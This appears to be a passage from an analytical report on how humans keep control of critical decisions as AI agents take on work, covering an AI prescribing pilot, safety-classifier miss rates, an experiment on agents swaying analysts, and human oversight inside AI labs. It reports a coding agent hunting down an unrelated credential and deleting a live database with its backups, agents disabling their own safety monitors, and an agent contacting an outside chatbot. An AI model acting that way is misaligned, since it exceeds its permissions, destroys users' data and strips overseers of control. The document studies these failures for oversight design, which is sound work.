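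If the physicians find no errors, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the error rate at 3% after the first 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. These are the lowest bounds the first two stages could give, and the real ones will probably be higher. To move to the next stage, the AI needs only 95% agreement with physicians, along with no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. At exactly 95% agreement, the upper bound on the rate of disagreement is about 10% after 100 cases and about 7% after 500.

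A disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, because two doctors may reasonably choose different creams. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. Physicians check the first 250 patients' cases at the time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they had found nothing wrong, the upper bound would have fallen to 1.2% after the first group and 0.24% after the second.

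The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If physicians notice only half, 500 reviews count as only 250, and the lowest possible bound doubles from 0.6% to 1.2%.

For acne cream, even a rate of 1.2% might be tolerable, since most mistakes would mean only that the treatment works poorly. But the same evidence is almost useless for judging the risk of rare disasters. Suppose the AI's choices cause a severe reaction in one patient in 100,000. There is a 99.5% chance that none of the first 500 patients would have one, and it would take about 300,000 patients without a reaction to show that the risk was no higher than this. The first two stages may also end in as little as 12 weeks, before some slow-acting harms appear. So 500 good results can justify letting an AI prescribe acne cream, but not letting it make a decision where a single mistake could kill thousands of people.

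The calculation would be invalid if a system behaved differently when people checked it, because the reviewed cases would no longer resemble the others. If an AI made no mistakes when it could tell that a person would review its work, but got 5% of other cases wrong, 500 reviews would still give an upper bound of 0.6% on its error rate. A program that picks acne treatments from a list is unlikely to do this, though the company could cause a similar problem by updating the model after the second stage. The danger is more serious with a general-purpose agent that can recognise a test. The best protection is to choose the cases for review at random after the AI has decided, so that it can't know which ones people will read. Utah's third stage is better than the first two in this respect, even though physicians review fewer cases.

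Nolla Health does much of the measuring itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the service but lets it share data with state-vetted outside auditors. The agreement also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for harm from the AI's output, so the company has a financial reason to look for serious errors.

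### Decisions that looked routine

A dangerous decision is hardest to identify in advance when it arises during ordinary work. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, about the deletion in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

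Crane had given the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a test copy of the system. When its credentials didn't match, the agent decided to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. That credential permitted any operation at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume had the same name in the test system and the live one. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

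TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, so the agent deleted them too. The rental businesses lost their reservations and new customer records, and Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive eventually helped recover data.

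The table considers whether each way of sorting would have stopped the deletion.

| Method | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Fixed list | Yes, if Railway had required a person to confirm the deletion of any volume. Crane's written safety rules didn't prevent it. |
| Threshold on irreversibility | Only if the sorter knew that the volume was live and contained its own backups |
| The AI's own doubt | No. The agent went ahead without asking. |
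| A second AI | Possibly, when the agent began to search for a credential, which Anthropic's classifier has a rule against |

The main point of the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) is also that the agent didn't stop to ask. It met an obstacle, guessed at the cause and acted on the guess, so a rule telling it to ask when unsure would have given no protection.

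The case is strong evidence against sorting decisions by task, because anyone asked to approve "fix a fault in the test system" would have thought it harmless. It is much weaker evidence against sorting them by action, because deleting a storage volume would obviously belong on a list of critical actions. People may therefore be able to recognise a critical decision just before it takes effect, even when they couldn't have recognised it at the start of the job.

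But the deletion did so much harm only because of earlier decisions. Someone had created a credential with unlimited powers, someone had left it in a file, and someone had designed a system that stored backups with the original data. Engineers make choices like these all the time, and each might have been harmless without the others. Anyone sorting decisions in advance would have had to foresee the combination. This is a good argument for restricting what an agent can reach, since a credential that worked only in the test system would have protected the live data even if nobody had recognised the danger.

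In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents on internal coding jobs had disabled or weakened the systems monitoring them (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). It said it hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. Any change to a monitor, however minor it looks, belongs on a fixed list of decisions reserved for humans, because it makes later mistakes harder to notice. Anthropic's default rules require its classifier to block an agent that tries to turn off logging or change its own permissions.

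### Decisions that are small singly and large together

People can lose control without making any critical decision. Suppose a town council makes 200 kinds of decision, from mending roads to placing children in schools, and hands one kind to AI each week. Each handover reduces the share that people make by half a percentage point. If the council only has to vote on changes of more than five points, it will never vote, and in less than four years people will make none of these decisions.

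In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that whole societies could lose control in this way, even if no AI disobeys anyone or conspires with other AIs. People influence economies and governments partly through deliberate acts such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems need their work. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

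The paper argues that these losses would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on changing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more workers. A sorter would find no decision to escalate, because a firm that replaces its accountants is making a decision about accounting, and the effect on citizens' power is too small to measure.

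The economist Tyler Cowen was not persuaded, because he expected people to keep owning AI systems. Ownership gives people some power, since an owner can replace an AI that performs badly. But shareholders already own companies without knowing most of what those companies do, and owners may let AI run a business because it earns more that way. They would then have the right to step in but might not know when they should.

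Sienicki and Sienicki make the more precise criticism that delegation alone doesn't show that people have permanently lost power, because they may still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They argue that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why each of these would fail. This seems right. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way for people to lose influence, but their argument is theoretical, and they don't establish how quickly it would happen or whether people could reverse it.

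For sorting decisions, the weaker claim is enough. If small handovers can add up to a large one, examining each separately will miss it, just as a limit on single payments misses 50 payments of £900. People have to keep a running total instead. The council could vote on the whole arrangement once a year, or whenever the AI's share rises by another ten percentage points. It could also run each department without AI for one week a year to see whether the staff can still do the work. Nobody has to recognise these decisions as critical when they arise, because a date or a total triggers them. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring human influence so that people notice any decline, though they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

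### Measured miss rates

For single decisions, we can settle the question by measuring how many critical ones a classifier misses. Several such tests of Claude Code's classifier have produced very different results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that used 128 requests, such as to clean up code branches or restart a service. The requests were deliberately varied in how specific they were, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. An AI judge, with some human checking, labelled 142 of the resulting 253 actions as dangerous. The classifier and the rules that run before it let through 115 of those 142.

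| Test of versions of the classifier | Dangerous actions it missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
| 1,053 planted commands in the study with paid testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases at Anthropic | 17% |
| 142 actions in the outside test | 81% |

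Part of the difference comes from the small sample. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. Most of the difference probably comes from what each test counted as dangerous. Sending secret data to a stranger is clearly wrong, while deleting old branches after a vague request may or may not be what the user wanted. BestHub's figures also imply that nearly half of the missed actions (51 of 115) were the fault of fixed rules, which allowed them before they reached the classifier.

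These results suggest that software can recognise most critical decisions of a known, clearly defined kind, but far fewer when the danger depends on what somebody meant. A company therefore needs to measure the software's miss rate separately for each kind of decision it wants to reserve for humans.

Planting known cases is the easiest way to get such figures, because testers don't have to search millions of decisions for a rare one. If a sorter catches all of 300 planted cases, its miss rate for cases like those is below about 1%. The tests are more convincing if the developer can't prepare for them. Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to improve the classifier, then tested the classifier on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks in the second set that the earlier version had missed,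 and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. But planted cases can represent only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

Two sorters can each find critical decisions the other missed, but comparing their results can still underestimate how many both missed. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, the testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 137 of those 143, or 96%. It caught only 89% of all the dangerous commands. The testers and the classifier both tended to catch the most obvious ones, so their agreement made the classifier look better than it was.

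Real use can reveal dangers that no tester imagined, if someone examines the sessions where they occur. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade how much harm each had done. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each action and 2.4% of those where the classifier did. The classifier did better in this comparison, but the comparison leaves out any harm in sessions that the safety systems failed to flag. An outside auditor could estimate that harm by grading a large random sample of the unflagged sessions in the same way.

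## Whether people who approve an AI's proposal judge it for themselves

When a sorter sends a critical decision to a person, the AI's proposal usually comes with it. The person may then miss an error in the proposal or let the AI settle a question that has no single right answer, such as how to measure whether a policy worked. Most research on automation has studied missed errors, which researchers can count, but an experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026 looked at questions with no single right answer.

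### An experiment with professional analysts

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) starts from the common assumption that an agent may write the code and run the numbers but the expert using it still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what caused an outcome. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, estimate how much an advisory programme helped the farms, and recommend whether to extend or end it. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists the five decisions this involved, each with two defensible options.

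| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustments | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | By how much each farm produces | Every farm equally |
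| What to recommend | End the programme | Extend it |

These choices can change the answer. If the advisers had persuaded farmers to buy much more fertiliser, for example, the programme might have raised yield per hectare but lowered yield per pound spent.

For each decision by each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The researchers gave the agent hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that no participant guessed that the agent had been assigned a side. Every participant worked with an agent, so the experiment compares people whose agents favoured opposite options.

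On the first four decisions, participants chose the option that their agent favoured 86% of the time.

### How often the agent changed the decision

Because a coin chose the agent's side, the agent favoured what the participant would have chosen anyway in about half of the decisions. Even an agent with no influence would have matched 50% of participants' choices. If nobody picked an option simply to oppose the agent, every 100 decisions divide roughly like this:

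- In 50, the agent favoured the option the participant would have chosen anyway.
- In 36, the agent favoured the other option and the participant took it.
- In 14, the agent favoured the other option and the participant turned it down.

The agent therefore changed about 36% of the decisions, far fewer than the 86% that matched its side. But in the 50 decisions where its side differed from the participant's likely choice, the participant followed it 36 times, or 72%. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 72 percentage points, the gap between the 86% who chose an option when the agent favoured it and the 14% who chose it when the agent favoured the other.

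Many participants probably had no view of their own before the agent gave one. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched.

Both options were defensible, so the result doesn't show that anyone chose badly. It also doesn't show whether participants found the agent's arguments convincing or just went along with them. These limits matter less for control than they would for accuracy, because either way a coin flip decided much of the analysis while the analysts believed they were doing it themselves.

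The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its side moved the recommendation by 17 percentage points, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.069, where researchers usually require less than 0.05). But the agent may still have shaped the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. The sides that the coin had assigned on those decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If it holds up, reserving only the final decision for humans is not enough to keep them in control of it. A minister deciding whether to extend a programme, for example, would also have to choose what counts as success and whose results to include, rather than leave those choices to an AI.

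### How far the result applies

The agents in the experiment were instructed to argue for one side, which might make them more persuasive than ordinary agents. But ordinary agents have preferences too. Without such instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A shared default like this could be worse than random preferences. If fifty analysts used agents that favoured random options, their analyses would vary, and readers could see that the answer depends on the method. When the analysts all follow the same default, they will mostly agree, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

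The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience with analysis. People working in their own field would probably resist more often. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Many people who approve AI proposals are in that position, because senior managers approve work from several fields.

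The study also used a single task with artificial data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration makes little difference to an effect as large as 72 points, but it gives more reason to doubt the borderline results, such as a 23-point rise in recommendations that contradicted the participant's own estimate (p = 0.11).

### What experts say about their own decisions

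After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% figure suggests that an auditor who read only the written explanations would seldom learn how much the agent had contributed. The participants' confidence wouldn't have helped the auditor either, because those who had followed the agent on every decision were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else. The low figure doesn't prove that the other participants were hiding the agent's influence or were unaware of it. People asked to justify a choice normally give their reasons without saying where they got them, and a doctor explaining a treatment seldom names the textbook.

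Psychologists found the same pattern long before AI agents existed. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards the first figure or opinion they encounter. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The listed price influenced the estate agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as it influenced the students. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

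Medicine provides early evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. When 50 professional readers of breast X-rays used software that helps detect cancer, the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding the difficult cancers. Six people are too few to show how common this is, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best experts are safe from automation bias, since their performance can fall furthest when they follow advice worse than their own judgment.

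### Approval in everyday work

The analysts made only five decisions in about an hour, while people who use agents at work may approve hundreds of actions a day. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. They may not be reading them, and not only because they get tired. Anthropic's paid testers let through most of the planted dangerous commands even early in a session.

Anthropic's staff can't read everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that reading it all would take even non-technical employees half their working week. By August 2026, agents working interactively with staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Employees have responded with tools that show them what the agents are doing, so they increasingly judge a summary of the work instead of the work itself.

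An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that as users of Claude Code gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting the agent run and interrupting it when they see a problem. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the study covered millions of interactions, and that software engineering accounted for nearly half of what agents did through Anthropic's interface for developers. The pattern may therefore differ in fields where mistakes are harder to see or undo.

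An interruption is better evidence of judgement than an approval, because the user must have noticed something. But users who interrupt only when something looks wrong will miss problems if they aren't watching. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's interviews with 12 people about watching agents work. Ten said they watched to catch errors, but 11 drifted off to other work, and seven of those to their phones or social media. One said about watching an agent, "I don't know what it's doing", and later, "I basically trust it."

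### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the first opinion has the most influence, people should form their own before they read the AI's. The experiment with analysts offers some support for this. Participants who had already taken a side usually gave way when the agent disagreed, but they kept to their side 40% of the time, compared with about 28% (14 out of 50) across all decisions where the agent's side differed from the participant's likely choice. The difference may have little to do with the order, though, because people who state a view early probably hold it more strongly.

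An organisation also needs a record of people's first judgements to tell whether they agreed with the AI or deferred to it. By comparing first and final judgements, it can count how often the AI changed people's minds and examine whether the changes were improvements.

The drawback is that the person has to do much of the work the AI was supposed to save. Suppose a review then takes an hour instead of 20 minutes. If the company with 100 reviewers did this for a random tenth of cases, it could complete 7,500 reviews a week instead of 9,000. The company could use the sample to estimate how much the AI sways its reviewers, but this wouldn't protect the other 90% of decisions.

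### Independent context

In the experiment, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and many participants didn't ask it to. One remedy is to show people the choices an agent made without asking them. Two 2026 studies tested this, one by Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto and one by the University of Washington. According to Pipeline Mag, people deferred less to the agent and considered more alternatives, but reviewing took more time or mental effort. Neither study involved coding agents or real stakes, and neither compared the method with having the agent ask questions before it starts.

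The extra effort is probably part of why it works, so a company that judges software by speed or ease of use would tend to remove it. Users might also prefer to have it removed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people liked and trusted AI models more when the models were quicker to agree with them.

Turner suggests a version that takes less work, a standing instruction for the agent to state each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide otherwise. This directly addresses the one-sidedness, but the agent still writes both cases and can leave out an option or argue for it weakly. Asking a second copy of the same model doesn't provide a much more independent view, because 91% of uninstructed runs end in the same five choices.

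Independent context has to come from a source other than the AI that made the proposal, such as the original data, a different model, or a colleague who hasn't seen the proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's model of delegation, independent information raises the chance that the person in charge knows the alternatives. Independence also determines how much protection a second approver adds. If two officials each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time and work separately, both miss it only 9% of the time. If both rely on an AI summary that omits the flaw, the second approval adds almost no protection.

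### Fewer requests

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which is a good reason to send people fewer approval requests, as Claude Code now does. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues recommend that organisations identify which decisions need independent human judgement and set aside time for them.

However, the analysts had only five decisions to make and still sided with the agent 86% of the time, so fatigue from repeated requests can't explain the result. Sending fewer requests helps people who have stopped reading, but not people who read a one-sided case and accept it. Saving reviewers time is therefore not enough to justify a critical core, because a reviewer with an hour for one decision may spend all of it reading the AI's reasons.

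### Checks of understanding

John Schulman suggested that an AI should teach people what they need to know before they approve an action, and even quiz them. The experiment shows how such a quiz could fail, although it didn't test his suggestion. The participants remembered their decisions and could give good reasons for them, but many of those reasons had come from the agent. Most participants would have passed a quiz with the question "Why did you choose this measure?"

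Better questions would cover what the proposal leaves out. An official who approves a change to the benefits office's software might have to give the best argument against it, name a finding that would reverse the decision, or predict what will happen to claimants who can't use the new online form. Someone other than the AI that wrote the proposal would need to set these questions. Passing would show that the official was able to judge the proposal, but not that they did, because an official who understood it perfectly might still approve it to avoid an argument.

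### Tests with planted errors

Organisations can partly measure whether reviewers judge for themselves by planting errors among the real cases. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images and records how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results they haven't been told, alongside those of real patients, or face sanctions.

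Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose two similar tests for AI companies. In the first, testers would hide flaws throughout the AI agents' work, such as a code change containing a secret way into the system, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. In the second, testers would plant flawed proposals among the decisions reserved for humans, such as whether to start a large training run, and count how many of those proposals people overrode.

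Hidden flaws planted in agents' work test the whole review process, including whether anything reaches a person. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 after other AI systems have filtered and summarised them. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 1% chance of reaching a reviewer. A reviewer who notices 80% of the flaws they see would then catch 0.8% of all those planted, and one who notices 40% would catch 0.4%. In that case, the company would gain far more by getting more flaws to reviewers than by making reviewers better at noticing them. Planted proposals test human judgement more directly, because a person has to approve every decision reserved for humans.

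Outside testers have planted failures to test the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies rely on human reviewers to catch what those monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the reviewers. Anthropic has said that it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

A test of whether people judge proposals for themselves has to count how many sound proposals they reject as well as how many flawed ones, because someone who rejects everything will reject every flawed proposal. A reviewer who overrides 80% of flawed proposals is exercising judgement if they override only 10% of sound ones, but not if they override 80% of those too. By this measure, the people approving coding agents' commands show a little judgement. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands,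 while users refuse 3% of ordinary commands, although the testers and users were different groups of people.

Reserved decisions are also rare, which makes it hard to test the people who make them. If executives catch all of five planted proposals, their true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, using the same 95% bound as for a sorter. If they catch all of 20, it could still be as high as 14%. But if a company makes ten real reserved decisions a year and adds 20 planted proposals, two-thirds of the proposals its executives see will be tests, and they will soon expect them.

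People behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues cite a US government report on covert tests at airports, and conclude that planted errors probably make detection look better than it is. An executive who thinks a proposal is a test knows that there is probably a flaw to find and that nobody will mind a refusal. In a real decision there may be no flaw, and refusing could delay colleagues for weeks. Suppose executives recognise a third of the planted proposals as tests and override all of those, but override only 40% of the rest. They would catch 60% of flawed proposals in the test but only 40% in real decisions.

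Airport screeners can't easily tell a projected weapon from a real one. A false proposal to train a new model is harder to disguise, because executives would know that no such project exists. Testers could instead alter one figure in a genuine proposal, such as the estimated chance that the model will evade monitoring, and restore the correct figure before the decision takes effect. They would need someone with the authority to halt the decision if the executives missed the change.

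Testing executives with planted errors would also miss what happened to the analysts, who approved no errors. An executive could catch every planted error and still let the AI decide every question that has more than one acceptable answer. To measure this, a company could copy Anthropic's experiment by randomly varying which of two acceptable options its agents recommend. If executives followed the recommendation about half the time, it would have little effect, but if they nearly always followed it, the AI would in effect be deciding. Twenty such decisions would give only a rough estimate, since following the recommendation in 17 of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The method suits choices like which supplier to use better than whether to train a more powerful model, because it lets chance influence real decisions.

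## Whether organisations under competition keep the decisions they reserve

Executives who judge every proposal themselves can't protect anyone once their company stops asking them, which it might do if rivals get ahead by skipping human approval. AI companies' own research is a hard test of whether people keep these decisions, because the companies compete closely and each could gain a lead by letting its AI agents build the next model. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research gathered the companies' published figures to see how much of this research people still control. They looked separately at who does the work, who reviews it, and who makes the decisions.

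### Doing the work

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into the company's own software. The figure was over 80% in May, and in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The May figure includes only the lines Anthropic could trace to Claude, and automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people wrote less than a fifth of the code.

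But whoever writes the code doesn't necessarily decide what it should do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* addresses this more directly, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the choices and fit the parts together. At the next level, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve. For example, when a training run keeps crashing, Claude collaborates if the engineer tells it which settings to test, and leads if the engineer only asks it to find and fix the fault.

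In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development. By August, it led 26% and either led or collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26%. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was grading its own contribution, so it could have overstated or understated it. But if Anthropic graded February's work in the same way, a constant bias couldn't explain such a large rise.

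OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. The table gives its estimates, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
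| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | – | 25% |

People at OpenAI will stay involved in writing that last kind of code for now, because agents working alone fail at it three times in four. The company can't delegate this work yet, but it hasn't reserved it for people, and agents' success rates on longer tasks roughly doubled or better in seven months. Work that people do only because AI can't do it yet is poor evidence of what they will keep.

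### Reviewing the work

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. One monitoring system checks their actions before they take effect. According to IT之家, it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions agents made that month, or more than 20,000 actions.

A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. That is one to two in every thousand, so the agents must produce between 50 and 100 million a week. AI then filters the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50 of them, or one in every 2,000 flagged and one in every one to two million overall. OpenAI's figures imply that it sends between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its coding agents' records to people.

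These figures cover only dedicated safety review. Employees also read some of what their own agents produce, so people see more than the figures show. Reviewing a small share could still be effective, because 50 well-chosen transcripts could include the worst incidents of the week. But that depends on AI systems choosing well, and neither company has published a test of whether its human reviewers catch planted errors.

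Code review shows how this delegation happens. As Claude produced more code, Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck. Claude now also automatically reviews proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. This makes it easier for people to do less review, though it doesn't mean they have stopped.

An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it checks, especially if both are copies of the same model. Even different models learn from much of the same text and from similar human graders. An agent usually corrects the mistakes it recognises before it hands in its work, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones it couldn't recognise, and a copy of the same agent probably can't either.

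Suppose a company's AI agents make 1,000 serious mistakes and each AI reviewer misses 100 of them. If two reviewers miss mistakes independently, about ten get past both. But if both reviewers are copies of the same model, and 50 of the mistakes are of a kind that model can't detect, about 53 get past both. A third copy would reduce this only to about 50, so the company would need a different kind of reviewer to catch the rest.

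Anthropic estimated that a review by Claude of every change to the company's code would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company says its engineers wrote the code with those bugs, so the estimate applies to how well Claude checks people's work, and Claude may do less well at checking its own.

Review also has to be fast enough to affect what the agent does. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent working at 50 times human speed could do about three weeks of human work in that time. Pistillo and colleagues call such a delay a window of temporary and unintended handoff.

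They also worry about a surge of flags. If one incident produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week would take nearly two years to clear them. The company would more likely add reviewers, hurry them, or let AI systems close most cases. Pistillo and colleagues point out that long delays could also lead the company to let AI shut down suspicious agents without asking anyone. That might be safer in an emergency, but people would then have delegated part of the response as well as the detection.

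### Making the decisions

People have kept more of the decisions than of the work or the review. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish direction-setting (choosing research questions and experiments) from authorisation (approving steps that would be very harmful or hard to reverse if they were wrong, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model).

Agents have begun to take over some of the work of setting direction. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was 0% if the strong model did no better than its supervisor and 100% if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents designed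 every experiment. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement on smaller decisions, using 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Researchers who choose well still have good reason to set the direction, but this reason will disappear if the models keep improving.

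Authorisation has changed least. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to expand, pause or release a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI still considered humans central to AI development. At the leading companies, senior decision-makers such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees give the most consequential approvals.

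However, OpenAI's statement describes what people do now. It doesn't promise that they will still do it when AI could do it better. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering requiring human review and approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it hasn't said which. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear which decisions any of these companies will keep for people however capable AI becomes. They suggest some candidates:

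- approving a costly training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- building further work on a particular version of a model
- delaying or pausing development because of a risk assessment
- weakening the oversight of agents
- retiring or replacing a model

Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes some of these decisions, such as whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project. Its omission of whether to relax the monitoring of agents matters because OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own monitoring, in effect making that decision for the company.

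### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about computers that also applies to research. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that haven't changed come to take up most of the time. If people hold a share h of the original work, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole process runs faster by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

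The table applies this to AI that works 50 times as fast as people.

| Share of the work people hold | Speed of the whole process | Share of the time that human steps now take |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 98% |
| 10% | 8.5 times | 85% |
| 2% | 25 times | 51% |
| 0% | 50 times | 0% |

Cutting the human share of a process from 10% to 2% makes it three times as fast, and removing the last 2% then doubles its speed. A company therefore gains most from dropping the last few human steps.

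Suppose a project takes 100 days, including two days for executives to decide whether to approve the result. Skipping their decision would save little time. If AI then does everything else 50 times faster, the other 98 days shrink to about two, and the decision takes up half of the project. It takes no longer than before and matters just as much, but it now looks like the main source of delay. A rival that skips it could finish twice as many projects in the same time. Anthropic has written that an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead once models help build their successors.

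Anthropic reported in its October study of employment that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives a rough check on these numbers. If AI works 50 times as fast as people, that figure implies that people still keep about 7% of the original work. If AI works only ten times as fast, they keep about 29%. In either case, removing all the waiting could make a session at most five times as fast.

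Pistillo and colleagues quote the 80% as evidence of a bottleneck, but don't explain how Anthropic measured it. The method matters because an idle session doesn't always delay work. If an employee leaves a session open for an eight-hour day and the agent works for 96 minutes, the session is idle 80% of the time, even if nobody needed the result before the next morning. The employee may also have been busy with other sessions. The figure fits Amdahl's law, but we can't infer from it how much faster research would go without people.

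Better evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

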